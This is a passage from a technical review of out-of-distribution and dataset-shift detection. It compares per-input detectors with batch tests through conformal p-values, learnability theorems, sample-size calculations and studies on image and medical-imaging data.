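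Their method uses the fact that the p-values of normal inputs depend only on how the scores rank. The joint distribution of these p-values is therefore the same for every detector and every kind of data, and a computer can simulate it with random numbers. The method uses these simulations to derive a curve *G*(*t*) such that, with 90% probability, the number of normal inputs with a p-value of at most *t* stays below *mG*(*t*) for every *t*. If 1,000 inputs yield 60 flags at some cut-off where *G* is 0.03, the upper limit is 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 false flags, or 50% of the flags.

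Song and colleagues tighten this limit in two ways. First, loosening the cut-off to flag ten more inputs adds at most ten false flags, so a tight limit at a strict cut-off also helps at looser ones. Second, a batch with many low p-values is unlikely to consist only of normal inputs, so the method can replace *m* with a smaller number. They tested the tightened limit in 100 simulated runs, each with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 new inputs, a tenth of which were outliers. It held at all cut-offs in 96 runs, against a target of 90. They note that the limit can be loose at any single cut-off because it has to hold at all of them, and that they have not extended it to shifts between the calibration data and the new data.

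### Valid p-values from a useless detector

All these guarantees limit false alarms, but none ensures that the detector will catch an outlier. A detector that ignored its input and returned a random score would still produce valid p-values. At the 1% level, it would flag 1% of normal inputs and 1% of outliers.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook draft by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), describes the same property in conformal prediction, which aims to give a range that contains the true answer with a stated probability. The guarantee holds even if the underlying model fits the data extremely badly. A bad model produces very wide ranges, which the user can see, whereas a bad score in outlier detection leads to missed outliers, which go unseen.

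### Ten outliers among 10,000 inputs

Suppose a good detector catches 90% of outliers at a 1% false alarm rate, and the batch again contains ten outliers among 10,000 inputs. It flags about nine of the ten outliers and about 100 of the 9,990 normal inputs. Only about 8% of the flagged inputs (9 of 109) are outliers, so a flagged input has about a 92% chance of being normal, even though the detector flags only 1% of normal inputs.

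In general, if β is the contamination fraction, the share of correct flags is

β × (share of outliers caught) / [β × (share of outliers caught) + (1 − β) × (false alarm rate)].

The same detector gives very different results as β changes:

| Outliers among 10,000 inputs | Outliers flagged | Normal inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
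| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

The AUROC is identical in all the rows that contain outliers, so an operator can't use it to tell how likely a flag is to be correct. Benchmark thresholds can also flag far too many normal inputs when outliers are rare. With ten outliers in the batch, an FPR95 threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs would produce about 500 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all ten outliers, only about 2% of the flags would be correct.

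For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to catch the same nine outliers at a false alarm rate of 0.09%. But a stricter threshold usually catches fewer outliers. For example, the detector from the earlier AUROC calculation catches 63% of outliers at a 1% false alarm rate and 48% at 0.09%. At the stricter setting, it would flag about nine normal inputs and five of the ten outliers.

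Flags can be useful even when only 8% of them are correct. A reviewer who checks the 109 flagged inputs finds nine of the ten outliers after looking at about 1% of the batch. But an automatic system that discards every flagged input would throw away about 11 normal inputs for each outlier it removes.

### Why nobody can guarantee detection

A detector learns from normal data alone, and the same normal data are compatible with any kind of outlier. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the consequences for families of situations, where each situation pairs a normal distribution with an outlier distribution. Detection is learnable for a family if some algorithm, given enough normal data, comes as close as desired to the lowest error that the available rules allow, at a single rate that holds for every situation in the family.

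"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm can learn the best available detection rule in every possible situation, unless the available rules all flag the same inputs. The obstacle is that normal inputs and outliers can overlap. Suppose working and faulty sensors can both give a reading of 0.8. The detector should accept this reading if faults are rare and flag it if they are common. The training data contain no faults and look the same in both situations, so the algorithm must treat the reading the same way in both and will be wrong in one of them.

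Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC. The outliers that occur determine whether a reading of 0.8 should rank as more suspicious than one of 0.3, and we can't tell from normal data which outliers will occur.

Detection can be impossible even if normal inputs and outliers never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of rules with a finite VC dimension (a measure of how complicated a pattern the rules can represent) if some of the rules accept infinitely many inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. With fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible greyscale images of 200 by 200 pixels has more than 96,000 digits.

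Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the algorithm use any rule and let the amount of data it needs depend on the situation. Although both changes make the task easier, detection without overlap remained impossible in general. Their proof also refutes an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if a perfect rule exists and ordinary classification with the same set of rules is learnable.

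Each rule in the counterexample accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. Outliers always take one particular value and normal inputs never do, so the rule that rejects only that value is perfect. But any finite sample of normal inputs leaves out almost every number, so it provides no way to distinguish the outliers' value from the other missing numbers.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if outliers make up a share β of the inputs, no algorithm can keep its expected error below β(1 − β) in every situation without overlap. For ten outliers in 10,000 inputs, that limit is 0.0999%. A detector that never flags anything has an error of 0.1%, so no algorithm can guarantee an error much lower than that.

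These worst-case results don't show that a given detector will fail on the outliers it encounters, and detection is possible under some restrictions. If every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from every normal input, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training input and flag the rest. It then never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data cover more of the normal region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is also learnable without such a gap if the normal inputs or the outliers have a smooth enough density.

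Other natural assumptions are too weak. One is that the normal inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, and that outliers never fall inside it. In two or more dimensions, this is not enough unless the normal inputs also have a density, which prevents them from piling up on the region's edge. For example, suppose nearly all normal inputs lie on the edge of a disc, and the detector accepts the smallest convex shape that contains the training data. That shape is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it misses almost the whole edge.

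Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data have favorable properties of this kind. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. On either view, the operator still has to justify an assumption. To use the distance rule, for instance, the operator has to know τ, a property of outliers that haven't arrived yet.

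### What classifier scores measure

The distance between normal inputs and outliers also depends on the representation. A network's features for cats and dogs can overlap even though the photographs themselves hardly ever coincide. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network that learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's training did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave no incentive to learn features that separate them.

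To see how much this affects larger networks, the researchers tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The outliers were photographs of other classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. For each pairing of a classifier with a set of outliers, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labeled examples of both normal and outlier features, information that no real detector has. On the harder sets of outliers, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

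*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* slightly overstates its case when it treats the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses these features. The oracle can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more. But the oracle had access to the outliers, and real detectors still did worse.

Part of their extra error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular outliers. The researchers used the outliers to choose the most informative directions in feature space, then computed the Mahalanobis score from those directions alone. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife. As in the learnability theorems, the right choice depended on outliers that a real detector would not have seen.

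MSP has a different weakness. It gives ambiguous normal inputs scores typical of out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network spreads its probability among those labels. Scores based on the network's outputs separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The opposite error occurs when a network assigns high confidence to an outlier. On images of striped textures, the classifiers' confidence was as high as on normal photographs, and detection was close to chance. In a further test of 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, MSP and similar scores let more than 60% of the outliers pass on average.

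A language model did even worse. It had learned to classify how one sentence relates to another, with an accuracy of 96.3%, and its uncertainty scores let more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets pass as normal. (One of these, SNLI, poses the same task with the same three labels, so some of its examples may have been harmless.)

The usual remedies helped only in part. Larger networks with more training data learn more features and generally detect outliers better. But even with a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD remained above 5%. An ensemble uses the disagreement among several networks to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as normal training data accumulate, though outliers are no less likely to appear. Generative models estimate the density of the inputs without relying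 on labels, but they fail in other ways.

Another approach is to train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers. This improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, for example through noise. If an operator needs the model to classify images from a new scanner correctly as well as flag them, the lost accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

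The most direct remedy is to add an "anything else" class. In one experiment, a network was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to the two classes it was trained to recognize. The method is useful when the operator can collect examples of the expected outliers, such as scans from a faulty machine. It offers little protection against outliers that resemble the normal classes more than they resemble the collected examples.

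## How many inputs does each need?

A batch test needs enough deployment inputs to distinguish a difference between *p* and *q* from chance variation, and it needs more when the shift is subtler. A per-input detector can decide on the first input that arrives, but it needs normal data collected in advance, and it needs more of that data when the operator wants a lower false alarm rate.

### The limit for a single input

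The total variation distance between *p* and *q* is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of inputs:

TV(*p*, *q*) = max over sets *A* of [*q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)].

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same input. A test that sees one input amounts to a set *A* of inputs that trigger an alarm. Its false alarm rate is *p*(*A*) and its power is *q*(*A*), so at a false alarm rate of α,

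power ≤ α + TV(*p*, *q*).

No score or model can beat this limit, because it follows from the definition of the distance. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) states the limit in terms of the two error rates of any test that uses a single sample, including tests whose results are partly random.

Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift moves the mean to 0.3. The total variation distance between the two curves is 0.12, so at a 5% false alarm rate, no test on a single reading can detect the shift more than 17% of the time. The best test raises an alarm when the reading exceeds 1.645, and it detects the shift only 9% of the time.

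With *n* independent readings, the same limit applies to the joint distributions of all *n*, which are further apart. *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) uses an inequality to show that the distance between them approaches 1 at least geometrically as *n* grows. In this example, each extra reading multiplies the bound on the remaining gap by 0.989. The best test now reports a shift when the average reading exceeds 1.645/√*n*, and its power is Φ(0.3√*n* − 1.645).

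| Readings | Distance between joint distributions | Limit on power | Power of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 17% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 41% | 24% |
| 69 | 0.79 | 84% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 92% | 91% |

Detecting a shift of δ standard deviations with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate takes (2.486/δ)² readings, so halving the shift quadruples the number needed.

For most distributions, the distance between joint distributions is much harder to calculate. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula for it that is correct up to constant factors. They note that a common shortcut, the Hellinger distance, is not enough on its own to determine how many inputs a test needs if the test only has to do slightly better than guessing.

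### What real batch tests add to the bill

The figure of 69 assumes that the operator knows *p* exactly. In practice the operator has only a reference set, which varies by chance too. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, allow for this with an effective sample size. (Their subject is whether a language model saw test questions during training, but the statistics are the same.) For *m* inputs in the batch and *r* in the reference set, it is

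1 / (1/*m* + 1/*r*).

If the two sets are equally large, each needs 138 readings instead of 69. With a reference set of 1,000, a batch of 74 is enough. With a reference set of 68 or fewer, no batch is large enough to reach 80% power.

The operator also seldom knows what kind of shift to expect. If the mean could move in either direction, 80% power takes 88 readings instead of 69, even with *p* known. A test that must detect any kind of shift needs far more. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) describes a test that compares two unknown distributions over a list of categories. If the list is a hundred times longer, the test uses 10 to 22 times as many samples. The proof allows a constant of 10¹⁰, so the formula is useful for estimating growth rates but not for choosing a batch size.

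The need grows most steeply when only part of the batch has changed. Shihab and colleagues analyze the same mixture as the earlier example of ten strange inputs, in which outliers make up a fraction β of the batch. If outliers score *e* standard deviations higher than normal inputs on average, the batch average moves by only β*e*. A test of the average score then needs about

*n* ≈ (2.486 / (β*e*))²

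inputs for 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate. For *e* = 3, that comes to 69 inputs when a tenth of the batch consists of outliers, about 6,900 at 1%, and about 690,000 at 0.1%. In a batch of 10,000 with ten such outliers, the power is about 9%, exactly what a single reading gave in the sensor example.

This happens because the test uses the average score. If some outliers produce scores that normal inputs never produce, one such score is enough to detect them. The formula is also unreliable for small batches, where the bell-curve approximation behind it is inaccurate. Shihab and colleagues tried the batch sizes it gave in nine settings that had passed their validity checks, and the sizes were wrong in all nine. Simulating the actual test gave better, somewhat conservative estimates.

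### Normal data for a per-input detector

The false alarm rate of a per-input detector depends only on normal inputs, so subtle outliers don't increase the amount of calibration data it needs. They just get past it more often. What drives the need is the false alarm rate itself. As *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) explains, no conformal p-value from *n* calibration inputs can be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a detector with a cut-off of α can't flag anything unless

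*n* ≥ 1/α − 1.

For a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

Making false alarms rarer takes far fewer additional inputs for a batch test than for a per-input detector. In the sensor example, going from 1 false alarm in 20 batches to 1 in 10,000 raises the batch size from 69 to 232. For a per-input detector, the same change in the false alarm rate per input raises the minimum calibration set from 19 inputs to 9,999.

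With the minimum of 9,999 calibration inputs, the detector flags only inputs that score higher than all of them, so a single extreme score sets the threshold. About 14% of calibration sets would then give a true false alarm rate more than twice as high as intended. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) offers a procedure to find a threshold that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a probability of 90%, such a threshold exists only if there are at least 23,025 calibration inputs.

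The precision of the false alarm rate depends on how many calibration inputs lie above the threshold. With *n* calibration inputs and a target rate of α, that number is about *n*α, and the relative error is roughly 1/√(*n*α). With 1,600 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, about 160 lie above the threshold, and Bates and colleagues consider a true rate over 12% very unlikely. To get the same relative precision at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator would need 1.6 million normal inputs.

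Limiting the false discovery rate can require just as many calibration inputs. According to *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), larger batches, stricter targets and rarer outliers all require smaller p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure was almost certain to flag nothing in the batch of ten outliers among 10,000 inputs. To flag just those ten at a target of 10%, it needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 for each. That again requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs, and with exactly that many, all ten outliers have to score higher than every calibration input.

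An operator with little normal data can use all of it for both training and calibration. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package that trains the detector several times, each time on a different part of the data, and scores the part left out. This allows smaller p-values, but the guarantee is weaker than with a separate calibration set. The package can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and use it to compute arbitrarily small p-values. Those p-values have no guarantee, because the curve has to extrapolate beyond the most extreme score observed.

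### Batch size in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues measured how detection improves with batch size, from 10 images to 10,000. Their 2018 experiments used small images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They created ten types of shift. Three added noise of different strengths, and three rotated, moved and zoomed the images to different degrees. One made adversarial changes, tiny alterations calculated to fool a classifier, and another removed images of one class. The last two combined a change to the images with a change in the classes. They applied each type to 10%, 50% and 100% of the data and repeated every test on five random splits, at a 5% significance level.

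The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's ten class probabilities. It detected 19% of all the shifts with batches of 10, 47% with batches of 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did much worse on small batches, because half the data went into training it. It detected 1% of shifts with batches of 10 and 21% with batches of 100, but 67% with batches of 10,000.

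For the best method, the fraction of affected data made a large difference:

| Batch size | 10% affected | 50% affected | 100% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% |

The 10% column overstates how well the test detects small shifts, because the two combined shifts affected more than 10% of the images. In one, every image came from a single class whatever the stated fraction, and in the other, half the images were always distorted. The test detected both every time with batches of 1,000. Without them, its average in that column at that batch size drops from 54% to about 43%. On the other hand, removing 10% of one class removes only about 1% of all the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit batches with 10% anomalous images better.

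The averages also combine very easy and very hard shifts. The test detected strong noise in 63% of cases with batches of 100 images and in all cases with 10,000. It detected the weakest noise in only 10% of cases with 10,000 images, not far above the 5% expected by chance. It detected the removal of one class in 7% of cases with batches of 100 and in 70% with 10,000. Batch size is therefore a poor guide to the chance of detection unless the shift is also known.

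Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the study at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They tested raw pixels and random projections with Kolmogorov–Smirnov, and raw pixels with MMD, but not the classifier's probabilities. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The two largest differences, each about 14 points, involved random projections. Very small samples may explain the one with batches of 10, but the one with batches of 1,000 remains partly unexplained.

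Their results also give a rough check on the rule that the number of inputs needed grows with the inverse square of the affected fraction. For noise, the median p-value of the raw-pixel Kolmogorov–Smirnov test fell below 0.05 at 50 images when all were noisy, at 200 when half were, and only at 10,000 when a tenth were. The rule predicts 200 for half and 5,000 for a tenth, but no size between 1,000 and 10,000 was tested. For rotated, moved and zoomed images, the test needed 200 images when all were affected and 500 when half were. When a tenth were affected, even 10,000 images were not enough.

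A badly designed comparison can raise false alarms even with a lot of data. Pullu and colleagues also inserted artificial changes into a company table of 137.5 million rows and monitored it. Three of their five tests raised alarms at 98% to 100% of the positions where they had inserted no change. They attribute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's false alarms to columns that act like identification numbers. The reference rows and the current rows came from different positions in the tables, so the values in these columns differed almost completely even when the rest of the data hadn't changed.

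Some of the shifts detected in Rabanser and colleagues' original study were harmless. Their method raised an alarm on MNIST's original training and test sets, which were supposed to come from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual images were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centered. Comparing the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected cut-off of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the researchers judged that the shift would not harm the classifier.

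The researchers found another harmless shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the reference images showed one half of the rotation and the new images showed the other half, the test correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. After they shuffled the angles at random, the test detected no shift.

### Why a few images can be better than one

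A generative image model can estimate the probability density of any image, called its likelihood. Flagging images with a low likelihood can miss out-of-distribution inputs. For example, the generative model Glow, when trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to its training images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute this to a property of high-dimensional distributions.

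A bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32-by-32-pixel color image, has its highest density at the center. But nearly every sample lies about √3,072, or 55, units from the center, because there is so much more space at that distance. The samples form a thin shell, known as the typical set. An image at the center would have a higher likelihood than practically any normal image and still be an obvious outlier. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a model of clothing images that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although the model never generated one.

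Their typicality test therefore looks for average likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. For a batch of *M* images, it raises an alarm if

| (1/*M*) Σ −log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H* | > ε,

where *H* is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training images. To set ε, the researchers took 5,000 normal images that the model had not seen, drew 50 random batches of size *M* from them, and used the 99th percentile of the resulting deviations.

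| Glow trained on | Batches from | *M* = 2 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |

The false alarm rate was 1% or 2% in all these cases. Averaging works here for the same reason as in the sensor example. The likelihoods of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs overlap, so a batch of two is often inconclusive, but the averages of ten images hardly overlap. But every shifted batch in these experiments came entirely from another data set, so the results don't show how the test would handle one house number among 24 normal photographs.

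In other cases, larger batches didn't help. PixelCNN, another generative model, assigned almost identical likelihoods to clothing and letters. The typicality test rejected 1% of letter batches at all three sizes, less than the 3% to 5% of normal batches it rejected by mistake. With the same model, MMD, which also used information about the images themselves, detected every batch of ten letters. It detected only 27% of batches of ten handwritten digits, while the typicality test detected 100%.

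A Glow model trained on celebrity faces had a similar weakness. CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR images while accepting the faces. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection.

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) tested typicality on single images, using a different model trained on CIFAR-10. When only low likelihoods counted as suspicious, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.16, meaning that house numbers usually ranked as less suspicious than CIFAR-10 images. Counting both low and high likelihoods as suspicious raised that AUROC to 0.69 but lowered the AUROC for faces from 0.88 to 0.77. They concluded that typicality had not yet succeeded for single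 inputs in general.

Their own method gets more evidence from one image by treating its 3,072 values as a series of observations. A model predicts each value from the ones before it. In normal images, the prediction errors should be uncorrelated, so correlations among them are a sign of an outlier. The AUROC was 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97 for faces. But Wang and colleagues warn that even a simple linear version of the method did well on such benchmarks, so a high score may only mean that two collections differ in texture, not that a model recognizes what the images show.

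### Comparing batch and per-image tools on aerial photographs

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three open-source tools. Alibi-Detect and NannyML test windows of 16, 32 or 64 images, while PyTorch-OOD scores images one at a time. The researchers trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and used two others as shifted data, keeping only the classes that the collections shared. In the case they report in most detail, the shift lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network from 98.2% to 84.4%.

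The window tools generally detected shifts better with larger windows, but the tests varied widely. The Cramér–von Mises test in Alibi-Detect, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov, detected most shifted windows even when each held 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance missed most shifted windows when they were small. The six per-image scores reached AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77 and had FPR95 values between 83% and 88%. Almansour and Tonguz conclude that window methods generally detect shifts better, while per-image methods respond faster.

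The comparison has a serious gap because its main results give no false alarm rate for unshifted windows. Its detection rate is the share of *shifted* windows that trigger an alarm, so a tool that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The Cramér–von Mises test may have a high rate because it is powerful or because its threshold is too loose, and the Hellinger distance may have a low rate because its threshold is too strict.

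The detection rates and the AUROCs also measure different things, since a detection rate applies to one threshold and one window size, while an AUROC covers all thresholds but only single images. For example, suppose the scores of normal and shifted images follow bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.773, the best in the study. At a 5% false alarm rate in both cases, the score would detect 28% of single shifted images, and the average score of 16 independent images would detect more than 99% of shifted windows.

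So the modest AUROCs are not evidence that the per-image scores contain less information than the window tests, which had 16 to 64 times as much data for each decision. The calculation is only an illustration, since real scores don't follow such neat curves. Shihab and colleagues point out that two scores with similar AUROCs can differ in how well their averages reveal a small contamination. A fair comparison would give both kinds of tool the same images, combine the per-image scores over each window, and set all thresholds to the same false alarm rate on unshifted windows.

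### Waiting for the batch to fill

Almansour and Tonguz measured each tool's computing time but left out the time it takes to collect a window, because that depends on how fast data arrive. In many applications, collecting the window takes longer than the computing. A drone that takes one image per second needs 64 seconds to fill a window of 64, while the per-image scores took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds to compute. With the drop in accuracy reported for ResNet-18, the classifier would make about nine extra mistakes before the first fully shifted window was complete.

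A shift can also begin partway through a window. In the sensor example with windows of 69, the window in which the shift begins contains about 35 shifted readings on average, mixed with normal ones. Each full window after that has an 80% chance of raising an alarm, so detection takes another 86 readings on average. If the mixed window raises no alarm, the total is about 120 readings, rather than the 69 in a single window.

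Smaller windows would give earlier chances to detect the shift, but they need a stricter cut-off because more windows mean more opportunities for false alarms. With windows of ten and the same number of false alarms per thousand readings, detecting the shift would take about 150 readings on average.

The clinic where the share of diseased patients doubled can look for the change by comparing how many scans the model flags before and after it. For 80% power, this comparison needs about 310 scans from each period. If the clinic reads 20 scans a day, it needs more than two weeks to collect the scans from after the change. A per-input detector can't shorten the wait, because no single scan shows the change.

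## When does one method see what the other misses?

At the clinic, the change can be detected only by testing the batch as a whole. If ten inputs among 10,000 are strange, it may take a check of each input to find them. Both methods can miss inputs that are rare but normal, and some of these are dangerous because the model handles them badly.

### A shift without outliers

Suppose the clinic's detector flags 5% of normal scans and its scores have the same distribution for diseased and healthy patients. When the share of diseased patients rises from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged scans becomes

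0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 5% = 5%,

exactly what it was before. More scans don't help, because the detector's output has not changed at all.

The scores may differ a little between diseased and healthy scans. If the detector flags 14% of diseased scans and 4% of healthy ones, its overall flag rate rises from 5% to 6%. An operator who counted the flags would need about 3,100 scans to detect this rise with 80% power, even if they knew the old rate exactly.

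Counting the diseased patients takes far fewer. Suppose the model classifies every scan correctly and the operator knows that the old rate was 10%. A one-sided test at the 5% level then has 80% power with

*n* = [ (1.645 √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 √(0.2 × 0.8)) / 0.1 ]² ≈ 69

scans, which the clinic collects in three and a half days at 20 scans a day. The square roots are the standard deviations of a single yes-or-no result before and after the change. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, and the exact figures are slightly worse. An alarm at 12 or more diseased patients among 69 has a false alarm rate of 4.0% and a power of 75%.

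A real model makes mistakes, and with the error rates assumed earlier, the clinic's model flags 13.5% of scans before the change and 22% after it. The same calculation then gives 115 scans. The earlier figure of 310 scans from each period was larger because it also allowed for a change in either direction and for uncertainty in the clinic's estimate of the old rate.

### Drift studies on medical images

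Real shifts rarely come with a known disease rate and a single number to count. Koch and colleagues tested whether batch tests could find changes in the mix of patients from the images alone. They used 130,486 retinal images and simulated each shift by drawing all the new images from one subgroup. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did best overall. With 1,000 training images, its detection rates were:

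| New images come only from | Batch of 10 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with another eye disease | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The lowest acceptable image quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The batch sizes in the column headings don't include the new images used to train the classifier, so the test needs considerably more data than they suggest. For the shift to women only, the test did no better than chance at first. It reached 79% with batches of 500 after the researchers increased the training set to 30,000 images. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, and women already made up 60% of the reference patients.

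A clinic that records each patient's sex could find the same shift almost immediately. If 60% of patients are normally women, the probability of six women in a row is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Koch and colleagues agree that monitoring patient attributes could reveal such shifts, but note that the relevant attributes are often unrecorded or unidentified.

They also tested a shift to images too poor to interpret, which the reference set did not contain. The classifier test detected this shift every time with about 100 training images and 50 test images from each distribution. Shifts toward small ethnic groups were easier to detect than a shift toward Latin American patients, who formed the majority. Koch and colleagues suggest that a shift toward a rare group resembles an out-of-distribution shift. The boundary between the two kinds of shift is therefore gradual, and a per-input detector may start to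 flag inputs from a group as that group becomes rarer in the reference set.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. The arrival of COVID-19 provided a natural experiment, because it brought a previously uncommon pattern of lung findings while other patients stayed away. An MMD test on compressed images and model outputs, with 500 images in each sample, detected the shift after a delay, even though the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

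Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by replacing part of a set of 4,000 images with images from one group. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. They could not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that replacing a given share of images changes the mix less when the group is already common. If the original sets matched the hospital's population, the first replacement raised the share of young patients from 6% to about 11%, and the second raised the share of older patients from 62% to about 73%. If each patient is coded as 1 for being in the group and 0 otherwise, the two changes are similar, at 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an increase in outpatients (19% of patients) was harder to detect than an increase in inpatients (57%).

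Sample size also mattered. When Kore and colleagues added male patients, the p-value with 500 images never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the set. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

The choice of representation can reduce the number of images needed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared tests on a model's outputs with tests on internal features, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. The best features came from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. With these features and 250 new chest X-rays, MMD detected 85% of shifts in the proportion of men and women. With 1,000, it detected all of them. One of the shifts lowered the share of women from 44% to 25%. If about half of Kore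 and colleagues' patients were men, their 40% replacement was a change of about the same size, yet their test needed 4,000 images. The hospitals and procedures differed, so the comparison is rough.

Tests on the outputs detected fewer than 5% of those shifts, no more than the false alarm rate. They also missed most changes of mammography scanner, detecting 25% with 250 examinations, while almost all the feature-based tests detected at least 80%. But tests on the outputs were much better at detecting changes in disease prevalence. Feature-based tests found fewer than half of those changes on average, even with 1,000 images. With that many images, running both kinds of test and correcting for the extra comparisons detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time.

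Roschewitz and colleagues use the difference between the two to identify the type of shift. At the clinic, their method would estimate from the model's outputs that 20% of the new patients are diseased. It would then resample the reference set so that 20% of its scans were diseased too, and compare the features again. If they no longer differed, the method would attribute the shift to prevalence. If they still differed, the images themselves must have changed, and a further test on the outputs would show whether the prevalence had changed as well. The type of shift matters because recalibrating the outputs can correct for a new prevalence but can make matters worse if the cause is a new scanner.

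With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 95% of the time and mixed shifts 85%. With 500, it identified scanner changes and similar shifts 89% of the time. Its weak point is the second comparison, where it takes a negative test result as evidence that nothing else has changed. It would therefore mislabel a scanner change too subtle for the test as a pure prevalence shift.

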